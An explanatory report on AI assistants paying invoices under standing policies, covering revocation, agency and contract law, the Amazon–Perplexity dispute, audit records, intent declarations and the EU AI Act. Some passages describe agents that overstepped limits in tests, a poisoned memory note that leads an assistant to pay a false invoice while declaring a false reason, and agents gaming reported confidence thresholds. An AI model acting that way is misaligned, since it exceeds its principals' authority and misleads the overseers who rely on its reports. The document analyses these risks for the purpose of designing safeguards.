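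The design is harder to apply when one organisation holds the permission and another carries out the action, as with the firm and its bank. Santos-Grueiro proposes a single-use permit for that exact action, which the second organisation uses up as it acts. But the permit can remain valid after the owner revokes her permission. If the permit lasts ten seconds and she revokes her permission one second after it is issued, the bank could still pay during the remaining nine, or slightly later if the clocks differ.

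A shorter permit narrows that gap but may expire before the service can use it. In one test, sixteen workers shared a single program, and almost none of their changes finished within 100 milliseconds. About 96% did on cloud machines, with a separate program for each worker. A permit of a few seconds would be short enough for supplier invoices. If that were too long, the firm would need revocable permits or a way to coordinate each payment with the bank.

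A check at the moment of payment would stop Weber's payment whenever it reached the bank, even if nobody had remembered it. But the owner couldn't use that check to find out on Friday evening whether anything else was still waiting. The owner can find that out with the quiescence protocol, and its barriers could use the same check.

### Effects that nobody can undo

If the bank accepted Novak's payment before its barrier was in place, revoking the policy doesn't bring the money back. The quiescence protocol records such payments but doesn't try to reverse them. The owner could ask Novak for a refund, but that would be a new action needing its own authority, so the assistant shouldn't request it under the policy she has just cancelled.

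A refund can restore the money, but if the assistant has emailed the firm's customer list to a stranger, no later action can make the stranger forget it. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover information that has already leaked, and he notes that a check on disclosure has to come before the message is sent.

It therefore matters where the service puts the commit point. If the payment software held each payment for two hours and then checked the policy again, a revocation during those two hours would stop the payment. Suppliers would hardly notice the delay. A hold would be less practical when someone needs the payment at once, so the owner would have to rely more on approval beforehand in those cases.

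### Services that can't confirm a stop

Suppose the bank answers every cancellation with "request received", whether it has dropped the payment or still plans to make it, and offers no way to check what happened next. The owner can't distinguish the two cases by studying the reply more closely or by sending the request again. The quiescence paper proves more generally that if a service offers neither a complete list of pending work nor an enforceable barrier, no verifier can always reach the right answer from the remaining evidence, so the verdict has to be "indeterminate".

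It might stay that way for good, even if the owner needs an answer by Friday evening. The verdict still identifies the service that hasn't given enough evidence, so she knows whom to call. She can also limit the damage in the meantime, for example by moving money out of the account. A guaranteed expiry may settle the matter too. If the bank releases all unused reservations after seven days, and its clock is reliable, she can be sure after a week that this one won't lead to a payment.

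### What the owner can establish today

Without such a protocol, the owner can still follow the same order by hand:

1. She withdraws the policy, switches off the mailbox rule and deletes Monday's job, so that no new work starts while she deals with the rest.
2. She revokes the bank token and any other tokens the assistant obtained with it. From here on, she uses her own bank login.
3. She removes Weber's payment from the queue and checks whether the software had already sent it.
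4. She asks the bank for the status of each recent payment by its reference number, and doesn't rely on the assistant's account of what it did.
5. After nine on Monday, she checks the scheduler's log and the bank account.

By Friday evening, she might know that Monday's job is gone, that Weber's payment never left the queue and that the bank will still pay Novak. This is enough for most purposes, but it covers only the places she thought to look. Monday's check could reveal a payment she had missed, though probably too late to stop it.

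A deployer can make withdrawal easier by preparing before anything goes wrong. The most useful step is to send all payments through one program that rereads the policy immediately before each one, which gives the deployer a single place to stop them. Khan has released such a program as an installable package, and it blocked all the failures in his tests, provided that every action went through it. The deployer should also rehearse stopping payments by sending one-euro payments to a trusted supplier, cancelling each at a different stage, and checking whether the money arrives.

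## When is a person or firm legally bound by what the system did?

If Weber's €410 payment leaves the queue at 17:05, five minutes after the owner cancelled her policy, the assistant has paid without permission, but the firm may still be bound by the payment. The law sometimes holds people to acts they never permitted, usually because an outsider had good reason to rely on those acts. It also sometimes lets people recover money from a payment they permitted.

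Most of these rules were developed for human agents, such as buyers, brokers and bookkeepers. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. American courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. A firm that pays in euros would probably come under another country's law, which may differ in detail, but would face much the same questions.

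### What a human agent can commit the firm to

Suppose the bookkeeper buys the firm's paper. Under the Restatement, she has actual authority to place an order if, when she places it, she reasonably believes the firm wants her to, based on what it has told or shown her. If the owner told her in January to reorder from Weber every month, and she learns in July that the firm is in a dispute with Weber, she may no longer have authority for the July order, even though nobody has changed the instruction. But if the owner no longer wants to buy from Weber and has told no one, the bookkeeper's authority continues.

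The bookkeeper has apparent authority if something the firm said or did leads Weber to reasonably believe that she may order for the firm. Her own claim to be in charge of purchasing isn't enough.

The firm can also ratify an order afterwards, and the order then has the same effect as if the bookkeeper had been authorised from the start. If she buys €900 of chairs without permission and the owner knowingly keeps them, the firm has probably ratified the purchase. The owner has to know the important facts and can't accept the chairs while rejecting the price.

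Actual authority can end in several ways, most of which take effect only when the agent finds out about them.

| What ends actual authority | When it ends | The difficulty for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of time | At the agreed date, or after a reasonable time if nobody set one | Software can apply a date but not "a reasonable time" |
| Changed circumstances | When the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer agree | The assistant may never receive the news |
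| Revocation | When the agent has notice of it | The message may reach the assistant but not the payment queue |
| The principal's death | When the agent has notice of it | The timer keeps running |
| The principal's incapacity | When the agent has notice that it is permanent, or that a court has found it | A gradual decline gives no clear signal |

The last row leaves a gap for the man who develops dementia while an agent pays his bills. Even a human agent could keep her authority through years of his decline, until she had the required notice. The opposite problem is that her authority could end when he loses capacity, which a written power of attorney can prevent.

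### Why apparent authority can outlast actual authority

Even after the owner withdraws the bookkeeper's authority, her apparent authority lasts until Weber can no longer reasonably believe that she acts for the firm. Suppose she has ordered paper from Weber for three years, the owner withdraws her authority on Friday, and she orders another €700 of paper on Monday. Weber has no reason to suspect that her authority has ended, so the firm has to pay.

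The rule puts the loss on the side that can prevent it more easily. The owner created Weber's impression and can correct it with one email. Without the rule, Weber would have to telephone the firm before accepting any order.

An owner who shuts down an AI assistant should therefore revoke its tokens and also write to the suppliers it has dealt with. Revoking a token stops the assistant from reaching the bank, but Weber won't know from this to ignore the next order from the assistant's email address.

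### Software is not a legal agent

In law, agency is a relationship between two persons. Both must agree to it, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. A comment in the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same position as if any other equipment had failed.

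The rules on apparent authority are still a good analogy, because they depend on what the firm did and what the outsider believed. If the owner tells Weber that orders from the assistant's address come from the firm, Weber can rely on that whether a person or a program writes the messages.

Actual authority is harder to apply to an AI assistant, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes. One could instead ask what a sensible bookkeeper would have concluded from the same information. This test is a fair way to judge whether the assistant should have stopped, but it doesn't give the assistant any legal duties.

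Bucci and Lu also say that human delegates can interpret an unclear instruction, ask about it or decline to act, while automated systems act as far as their rules permit. Their claim is too strong for agents built on language models, which do ask questions. But the agents that overstepped in Zhang and colleagues' tests often asked too late, so the owner still has good reason to spell out the limits.

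The analogy to a bookkeeper fails when someone has to pay for a mistake. A bookkeeper who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the firm, or an outsider who relied on her claim to be authorized. The assistant has no money and can't be sued, so the firm bears the loss unless a contract or some other rule shifts it to the vendor, the bank or the supplier.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

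If the firm's assistant orders paper at two in the morning and Weber's software confirms the order, no person has agreed to anything that night. The two programs can still form a contract under the US *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", meaning one that a person uses to start an action or respond to a message without anyone reviewing it. Despite the name, the drafters regarded the program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, and left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly.

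The Act's special rule for errors protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's program, provided the program gave no chance to correct the mistake and the individual reacts promptly. It wouldn't help the owner if her own assistant ordered 100 boxes instead of ten. For errors outside the rule, the firm has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

The *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a United Nations text for countries to adopt, also covers actions that no person reviewed. The parties can agree how to attribute these actions. Otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This exception might cover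 an order for 100 boxes from a firm that always buys ten, but it wouldn't cover an order for 12.

The European Law Institute, a private body that proposes legal reforms, deals with consumers in its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025). These rules too start by attributing a digital assistant's actions to the person who uses it. Consumer protection law still applies to the resulting contract, so a shopper wouldn't lose her rights by letting software place the order. The proposals have no legal force of their own, and they wouldn't cover the owner's purchases for her firm.

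None of these rules fully settles whose knowledge counts when a program makes a deal alone. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's exchange, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake B2C2 must have known about. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't foreseen the fault or set out to exploit it, so the majority held that the trades were binding. The one dissenting judge would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

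A standing policy raises the same choice. On the majority's approach, a court would look at what the owner knew from when she wrote the policy until the payment. If she wrote it in January and learned in June that a supplier kept sending wrong bills, she couldn't rely on not having known this in January.

### Recurring payments as a settled example

People have long given standing authority for recurring payments, such as a monthly gym fee. In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the *Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, covers electronic payments from consumers' accounts that recur at substantially regular intervals. The consumer authorises them once, in writing or an electronic equivalent, and receives a copy. If the amount changes, she is entitled to notice at least ten days before the payment, though she can choose to be notified only when the amount falls outside an agreed range.

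She can stop a payment without the gym's consent by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due. A phone call is enough, though the bank may require written confirmation within 14 days. If she tells the bank that she has withdrawn the whole authorisation, the bank must also block the gym's later payments, without waiting for the gym to stop requesting them.

The rule works well because the duty to stop falls on the bank, which holds the money. It wouldn't help the invoice firm much, even in the United States. The firm's account isn't a consumer account, invoices don't arrive at regular intervals, and three business days' notice is too long for a payment already queued on Friday afternoon.

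Regulation E is less clear for a consumer with an AI assistant. It limits her losses from unauthorised transfers, but if she gives someone her card or login, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule was written with people in mind, and a bank could argue that her assistant is only a tool, so its transfers are hers. She would do best to notify the bank as soon as she withdraws the assistant's access.

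### The three invoice cases

In the first case, Weber bills €460 for paper that the firm had ordered at €420. The assistant checks only the supplier, the order number and the €500 limit, so it pays. In the second, the assistant pays Weber the correct €410 just after the owner cancels the policy. In the third, a fraudster copies a €450 Weber invoice, changes the account number and receives the money. The likely results under general American principles are as follows.

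| | Is it the firm's payment? | Can the firm recover the money? | Does it still owe Weber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment within the policy | Yes | Probably €40, from Weber | No |
| Payment after cancellation | Usually, unless the bank had time to stop it | Not from Weber, if the bill was due | No |
| Payment on a forged invoice | Usually | From the fraudster, if anyone can find him | Yes, €450 |

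The overpayment was within the assistant's authority, so the bank did nothing wrong. But permission to pay a bill isn't an agreement to a higher price. People can usually recover money they paid by mistake and didn't owe. Weber could hardly claim that the assistant had accepted the new price, since Weber knew what the order said.

In the second case, the assistant's lack of authority matters less than the debt. The firm owed Weber €410 and has now paid it. If the paper was faulty, the owner can no longer withhold the money, but she still has her claim over the paper. Her position against the bank depends on when she told it. Under Article 4A of the *Uniform Commercial Code*, which covers most transfers between American businesses, a cancellation works only if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on it before accepting the payment. Cancelling the policy in the assistant's settings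 doesn't notify the bank. Bucci and Lu consider some race between revocation and action unavoidable, and want rules set beforehand on whether an action under way may finish. The owner could put such a rule in her contracts with the vendor and the bank.

A new order after cancellation would be more serious, because the firm wouldn't already owe the money. If the assistant emailed Weber on Monday to order another €700 of paper, Weber could probably rely on its apparent authority. Even without that authority, the firm would probably have ratified the purchase if the owner discovered the order and knowingly used the paper.

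The fraudster used the forged invoice to carry out their intent, but the bank received the instruction from the firm's own system with valid credentials. Article 4A also generally lets a bank rely on the account number if it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people. The firm still owes Weber, because Weber did nothing to suggest that the fraudster could collect its money. The firm might have an argument if Weber knew that someone had broken into its mailbox but didn't warn customers.

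All three cases start from a policy the owner wrote. Suppose instead that a software update adds automatic reordering and switches it on, and the assistant then buys €300 of paper. The owner could argue under the UNCITRAL text that she never used the system for that purpose. Weber could reply that it had often dealt with the assistant and had no way of knowing about the update. If the firm has to pay Weber, whether it can recover the money from the vendor will depend on their contract and on the law of negligence or defective products.

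### When the service objects to the agent

If the assistant logs in to a supplier's online shop, it may need the supplier's permission as well as the firm's, because the supplier may refuse to let software use the account. Amazon and Perplexity are in a lawsuit over this. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user.

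In a letter before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, and had then changed course. Amazon sued in November 2025, objecting particularly that the Assistant didn't identify itself with a user-agent string, a label that software sends to websites. The label would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

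Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026, a district judge found that Amazon was likely to win. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a central question was whether the user's consent was enough or the website's terms controlled, and the judge sided with Amazon. She ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out, but stays during the appeal prevented the order from taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

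The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside on 4 August. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The browser on the user's machine requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but don't contact Amazon's servers directly. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or company. The court considered the Assistant a tool and concluded that the user gains access with its help.

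Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions belong to Perplexity. It relied on an earlier case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told the company to stop. But Smith pointed out that the court in that case had assumed Power Ventures had access and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. He also noted that courts read unclear criminal laws narrowly, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

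Because the court found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, it didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough when the service objects. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs). It noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

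The ruling may not cover every kind of agent. In the court's account, the Assistant needs the user's direction and works through her browser. Claude Code's scheduled tasks run on Anthropic's servers, so if one opened a shop's website, those servers would contact the shop without a new request from the user. A court might still attribute the visit to the user who wrote the task, but it couldn't rely on the same technical facts.

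### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) says the complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law.

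The district judge has since dismissed part of the amended lawsuit. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December the judge let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The type of device could matter because the August ruling depended on how data moved between the user's machine, Perplexity and Amazon. No court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law.

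Amazon has also used its terms against Muse, Meta's AI assistant. In September, shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that these conditions are an agreement with the shopper, and Meta isn't a party to it. So the more firmly the law treats an agent's visit as the user's own, the more likely the user is to be the one who broke the terms. If an owner's assistant used Weber's shop against its rules, she could lose the firm's account there, even though she was entitled to buy the paper herself.

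### Should the user's permission be enough?

Perplexity argues that the dispute is about a user's freedom to choose her helper. In a company post quoted by CX Dive, it accused Amazon of not believing in a customer's "right to hire labor". The comparison to hired labor is somewhat persuasive, since few shops object when an assistant orders for her employer. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so it may have commercial reasons to exclude others.

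Amazon says that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Constantin reports that Amazon compares this to the relationship between food delivery apps and restaurants. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's expert described only one security risk involving a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. But weak evidence against one product doesn't show that agents in general pose no risk to shops.

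Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, look for a position between the two. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke that authority, and the proxy must act as her representative and do nothing she couldn't do herself. The right wouldn't permit the proxy to bypass security checks, ignore limits on how often it may send requests, or expose other people's data. It also wouldn't entitle the proxy's maker to access a platform without a user.

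They use an economic model with three parties: the user, the agent's maker and the platform. Each invests before knowing how the others will behave. Suppose the owner spends a month setting up her assistant to order through Weber's website, and its maker adapts the software to the site. If Weber can ban the assistant at will, Weber can wait until they have done the work and then demand a fee. Economists call this hold-up. The owner and the maker can foresee it, so they invest too little.

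If the owner has an unconditional right to use the assistant, Weber can no longer make this threat. But an assistant that checks prices every second might slow the site for other customers, and because its maker doesn't pay for the slowdown, the maker has too little reason to prevent it.

Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation. An agent that met set standards for authorisation, security, data use and auditing would have protected access, and the platform couldn't refuse it merely for being automated. The platform could still block any other agent. In their simulations, this arrangement wastes less value than giving control to either the user or the platform. But they chose the figures to illustrate the model, so the results aren't estimates of what would happen at Amazon or any other company. They also find that users should have more control where their own effort and the agent's skill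 create most of the value, and platforms should have more where privacy or system security matters most.

Certification would do more to address Amazon's complaints about secrecy and security than its claim that a business may choose whom it deals with. Someone would also have to set the standards, test agents and check them again after each update. The proposal isn't law, so neither side in the Amazon case can rely on it.

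The strongest part of the argument is that the platform should have to give a reason for refusing. A shop that blocks an agent for sending too many requests is protecting its service, but blocking a careful, identifiable agent mainly because it ignores advertisements protects the shop's income at the customer's expense. Until a court or legislature limits when the shop can refuse, though, the owner should assume that her permission binds only her, not the shop. She should check whether Weber's terms allow automated ordering, and use an official connection for software if Weber offers one.

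## How can an action be traced to its authority, and what do official rules ask?

In October, the firm's accountant finds the €180 payment from July and asks who authorised it. The owner was on holiday when it was made and doesn't remember the bill. The bank statement shows the date, amount and supplier, but who authorised the payment depends on a policy the owner wrote in June and on how the assistant's software applied it.

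### A record for one payment

If the owner had requested the payment herself, the accountant would find most of the answer in her message, which would show who wanted it, what she permitted and why the assistant acted when it did. Under a standing policy, those facts come from different places and dates, so the software has to gather them when it pays.

The middle column below is a full record of the July payment. The last column shows what would remain of that record if the assistant used a service account (a login for software) that it shared with the accounting package and a script that pays refunds.

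| Part of the record | Full record | Log under a shared service account |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The firm, with the owner acting for it | Missing |
| Grant | Her signed approval of the policy on 28 June | Missing |
| Policy version | Version 2, with limits of €500 an invoice and €3,000 a month | Missing |
| Trigger | The supplier's invoice, received at 09:14 on 14 July | Missing |
| Acting system | The invoice assistant, with its model and software version | "finance-service", which could be any of three programs |
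| Credential | The identifier of the token issued for that run | The shared account's key |
| Action | Pay €180 to the supplier's known account, against a matching order | "Payment created, €180" |
| Effect | The bank's reference and its confirmation that the money left | Perhaps the bank's reference |

The accountant might guess from the timestamp in the shared log that the assistant made the payment. But the log would show only that the account was able to pay, and three programs had that ability, each for a different reason.

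The policy version is easy to overlook. If the owner lowers her limit to €400 in August, anyone who compares a €450 payment from July with the current policy will wrongly conclude that the assistant exceeded its authority. The firm therefore has to keep the old policy's wording as well as its version number. AgentBound's signed receipts record which rules applied by including their identifiers.

The log needs separate entries for an action and its effect because the bank may refuse a payment, or complete one after the assistant has lost its connection. The credential entry should identify the token without containing it, because otherwise anyone who could read the log could use the token.

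A complete record shows which permission the software relied on, but it doesn't prove that the payment was authorised. The accountant still has to compare the invoice with version 2 of the policy.

### The provenance chain in "Artificial Id"

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) explains why a credential can't replace such a record. Many authorisation systems assume that an important action traces back to a user's request, or to fixed software carrying out that request. But an agent with a standing purpose can choose an action later, as conditions change, so the fact that it holds the user's credential is poor evidence that the user authorised that action.

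He proposes recording a chain from the user's delegation, through the agent's identity and current authority, to the action it chose, the model or tool it used and the external change it caused. The record doesn't have to include the model's private reasoning. Unlike the invoice record, the chain has no separate place for the trigger or the policy version, and the accountant would need both.

The proposal is part of a larger design that includes an "artificial id", a component that would influence whether a system continues, stops or changes what it is doing, while a language model works out how. Two other layers would be outside the id's control. One would enforce the user's delegation, and the other would record whose delegation, which agent and which tool produced each outside effect. The id couldn't widen its own permissions or erase the record.

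Shkolnikov's experiment doesn't test any of this, because it had no users, credentials or delegations. He simulated a bacterium whose controller had only 20 parameters, and controllers that stayed near food lasted longer and left more copies. In one version, the surviving controllers pushed constantly backwards instead of using their sensors, which he hadn't intended. He lists nine risks of persistent agents and marks six "not tested", including the loss of attribution. The case for the chain therefore rests on his argument, which is sound for any agent that acts under a standing grant, whether or not it has an "id".

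### Declaring a reason before acting

A record of authority doesn't explain why the assistant chose a particular action. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that agents declare their reasons before each action. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sato submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual, so it has no standing as a standard. This version expires on 30 December 2026.

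For the July payment, the process would work like this:

1. The assistant asks to pay the invoice and attaches a declaration. This identifies the action and the mandate that carries the assistant's authority. It also gives the assistant's goal, its reasoning, its confidence from 0 to 1, and whether it thinks a person should decide.
2. A governing component checks that the declaration is complete and belongs to this mandate and session.
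3. The component signs the declaration and adds it to a log.
4. Only then does the component apply the firm's access policy, which may take the declared reasoning and confidence into account.
5. If the policy permits the payment, it goes ahead and the component logs the result.
6. The component compares the name of the requested action with the name of the action carried out.

The component signs the declaration first, so the assistant can't invent a reason after a payment goes wrong. This protection is stronger if the component runs separately from the agent and the agent can't access the signing key. Sato also allows a weaker version in which the component runs inside the agent's software.

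Sato treats standing policies slightly differently from requests. An agent can declare that it is following an instruction or a predetermined rule. It must identify the source of an instruction but not of a rule, although every declaration identifies a mandate. The declaration doesn't have to include the rule's version, so the accountant could learn that the assistant was applying a rule in July without learning which wording it applied.

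### What if the declared reason isn't the real one?

A language model can give a reason that had no influence on what it did. Sato accepts that a declaration isn't proof, but he also claims that a reason committed in advance can't be rebutted, unlike one reconstructed later. That claim is too strong, because the signature proves that the agent made the statement before it acted, but the agent could have signed a false statement.

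Suppose the misleading note in the assistant's memory leads it to pay Weber €450 for a bill that matches no order, while declaring that the bill matches order 1187. Sato's final check would find nothing wrong, because the requested and completed actions are both called "pay invoice" and the check doesn't compare amounts, payees or reasons. But ordinary software can check the claim about order 1187 against the firm's records and refuse the payment.

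If the assistant declares instead that prompt payment will please Weber, nobody can establish whether that thought influenced the model. This doesn't matter for the accountant's question, because the owner never made pleasing a supplier a condition. Sato himself allows a reduced declaration that omits the goal, reasoning and confidence but keeps the mandate and the action.

The objection is much more serious if a declared reason or confidence level helps an action get approved, because the agent may then learn what to declare. Sato's draft requires a refusal to list the fields that would have led to approval had they been different. In his example of the accompanying guidance, the agent learns that the required confidence is 0.75 or above. An agent under pressure to finish could report 0.75 next time. Elsewhere, Sato warns developers not to reveal such thresholds.

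Sato's main protection is a warning when an agent's confidence doesn't match its results. Over at least ten declarations, the component divides the number of refusals and referrals to a person by the number of declarations with a confidence of 0.80 or more, and it issues the warning if the result is above 0.40. But the formula counts every refusal, including those where the agent's confidence was below 0.80. If an agent makes five high-confidence requests that all succeed and five low-confidence ones that all fail, it scores 1.0 and gets a warning for overconfidence, even though its confidence matched the result all ten times.

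Declared reasons are still useful as evidence when investigating mistakes. If the assistant declares that it is paying early because the owner usually does, she can trace the payment to the faulty note and correct it. But the payment software shouldn't accept a declared reason as grounds for paying.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on logging and human oversight cover only high-risk systems, which include some used in employment, education and credit assessment. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't cover the owner's assistant. They would if she also used it to screen job applicants.

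For a high-risk system, four articles matter most here:

- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- **Article 14:** people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to override it or stop it safely.
- **Article 19:** the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
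- **Article 26:** the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if a serious risk appears, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months as well.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

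Article 12 doesn't require logs to record a principal, a grant or a policy version, and it lists required fields only for certain biometric systems. A high-risk agent's logs could therefore comply with the Act but lack the information needed to answer the accountant's question. The article also doesn't require an agent to declare its intent. Sato describes his declarations as the mechanism that satisfies Article 12, but this is his own interpretation.

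The six-month minimum is also short for a standing policy. If a deployer kept logs for only six months, a record from July could be gone by February while the policy behind it was still in force. Accounting law may require a firm to keep the invoice and the payment record for years, but not necessarily a record of the trigger or the software version.

### Data protection: purpose, storage and consent

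The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It protects information about identifiable people, such as a self-employed supplier's name and bank account. The European Commission has proposed changes to it, but these are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. If the firm collected a supplier's account details to pay her, the assistant can't use them for whatever task comes up next. Once the firm no longer needs the data for those purposes, it must stop keeping it in a form that identifies someone. This applies to the assistant's memory as well as to the firm's financial records. The firm may need the payment record for its tax return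 long after it has any reason to keep the assistant's notes on the supplier's family or health.

The action record contains personal data too, so the firm can't keep everything just in case a question comes up. For example, it could keep the policy version, the invoice number and the bank's reference, and delete the assistant's copy of the email conversation.

Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. This consent differs from the owner's permission for the assistant to act. A supplier usually can't stop the firm from keeping her invoice by withdrawing consent, because the firm can rely on its contract with her or on its bookkeeping duties instead.

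Consent can still limit a standing policy. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to email each customer an offer on the customer's birthday, and the firm relies on the customers' consent. One customer, whose birthday is 10 May, withdraws his consent on 3 May. The assistant must not send him the email, even though the owner's policy hasn't changed. The software therefore has to check the customer's consent before each message, because someone other than the principal can withdraw it.

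### American questions and Singapore's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far asked questions about agents' authority but has not set rules. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), invited comments until 2 April on a possible demonstration project. The paper asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey its intent, and how organisations can link its actions to a person's authorisation. It also asks how to keep tamper-proof logs, how to revoke an agent's keys, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

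One of their questions is whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for a task. This matters especially for standing policies. If the invoice assistant got a new identity for every run, a stolen credential would be less useful, but the accountant would need another way to connect July's payment with August's, such as a reference to the same policy in both records.

The project would initially cover agents inside organisations and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. Interest is high. The notice for a November 2026 talk, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, puts the number of formal responses at more than 600. (Galluzzo is one of the concept paper's authors.)

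Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, has gone further by publishing guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which it updated in May and June. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

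IMDA recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before deployment and requiring approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It recognises that people can't continuously watch every agent when there are many. Organisations should therefore audit whether oversight still works, for example by tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. If an owner approved 200 payments in a row, each within two seconds, those figures would give her firm reason to doubt her approvals.

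IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", meaning what it can do, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. But it also calls action-space "authority" or "capabilities", and defines it by the agent's tools and its permissions on them. This works if the permissions match what the principal allows. If the bank token could send €9,000 to a stranger, IMDA's definition would put that payment within the assistant's authority, even though the owner never permitted it.

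### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, keeps those two ideas apart. It proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single document that records what one agent may do in one workflow. Organisations can adopt it voluntarily, and it has no legal force. The same agent would need a second profile for a different workflow. For the invoice assistant, the seven sections might look like this:

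| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Pays approved suppliers; never changes their bank details |
| B. Operating context | The mailbox, order records and bank account; suppliers in two countries |
| C. Authority and consequential events | May pay matched bills under €500; must ask about new accounts |
| D. Controls and enforcement | Payment software checks every limit; the owner can stop all payments |
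| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and the error rate needed before anyone raises the limit |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Payments, mistakes, near misses and software updates |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | The owner's approval, with a review every three months |

The profile covers how long authority lasts in more detail than the official texts. Under it, access to tools should have a time limit. Section G sets regular reviews, and a new tool, a wider scope, an incident or a change in the agent's behaviour should lead to a fresh authorisation. When the organisation retires the agent, it should revoke the agent's authority, remove its credentials, close automatic routes into the workflow and hand unfinished tasks to someone else.

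Under the profile, an agent's designers should also describe what it remembers between sessions, how long it keeps that information and how the memory affects its autonomy. For events with significant consequences, the organisation should be able to reconstruct which information and tools the agent used, who approved the decision and what happened. An organisation that didn't count a €180 payment as significant might not keep these details. The owner would have to set the threshold low enough to cover many small payments that add up to €3,000.

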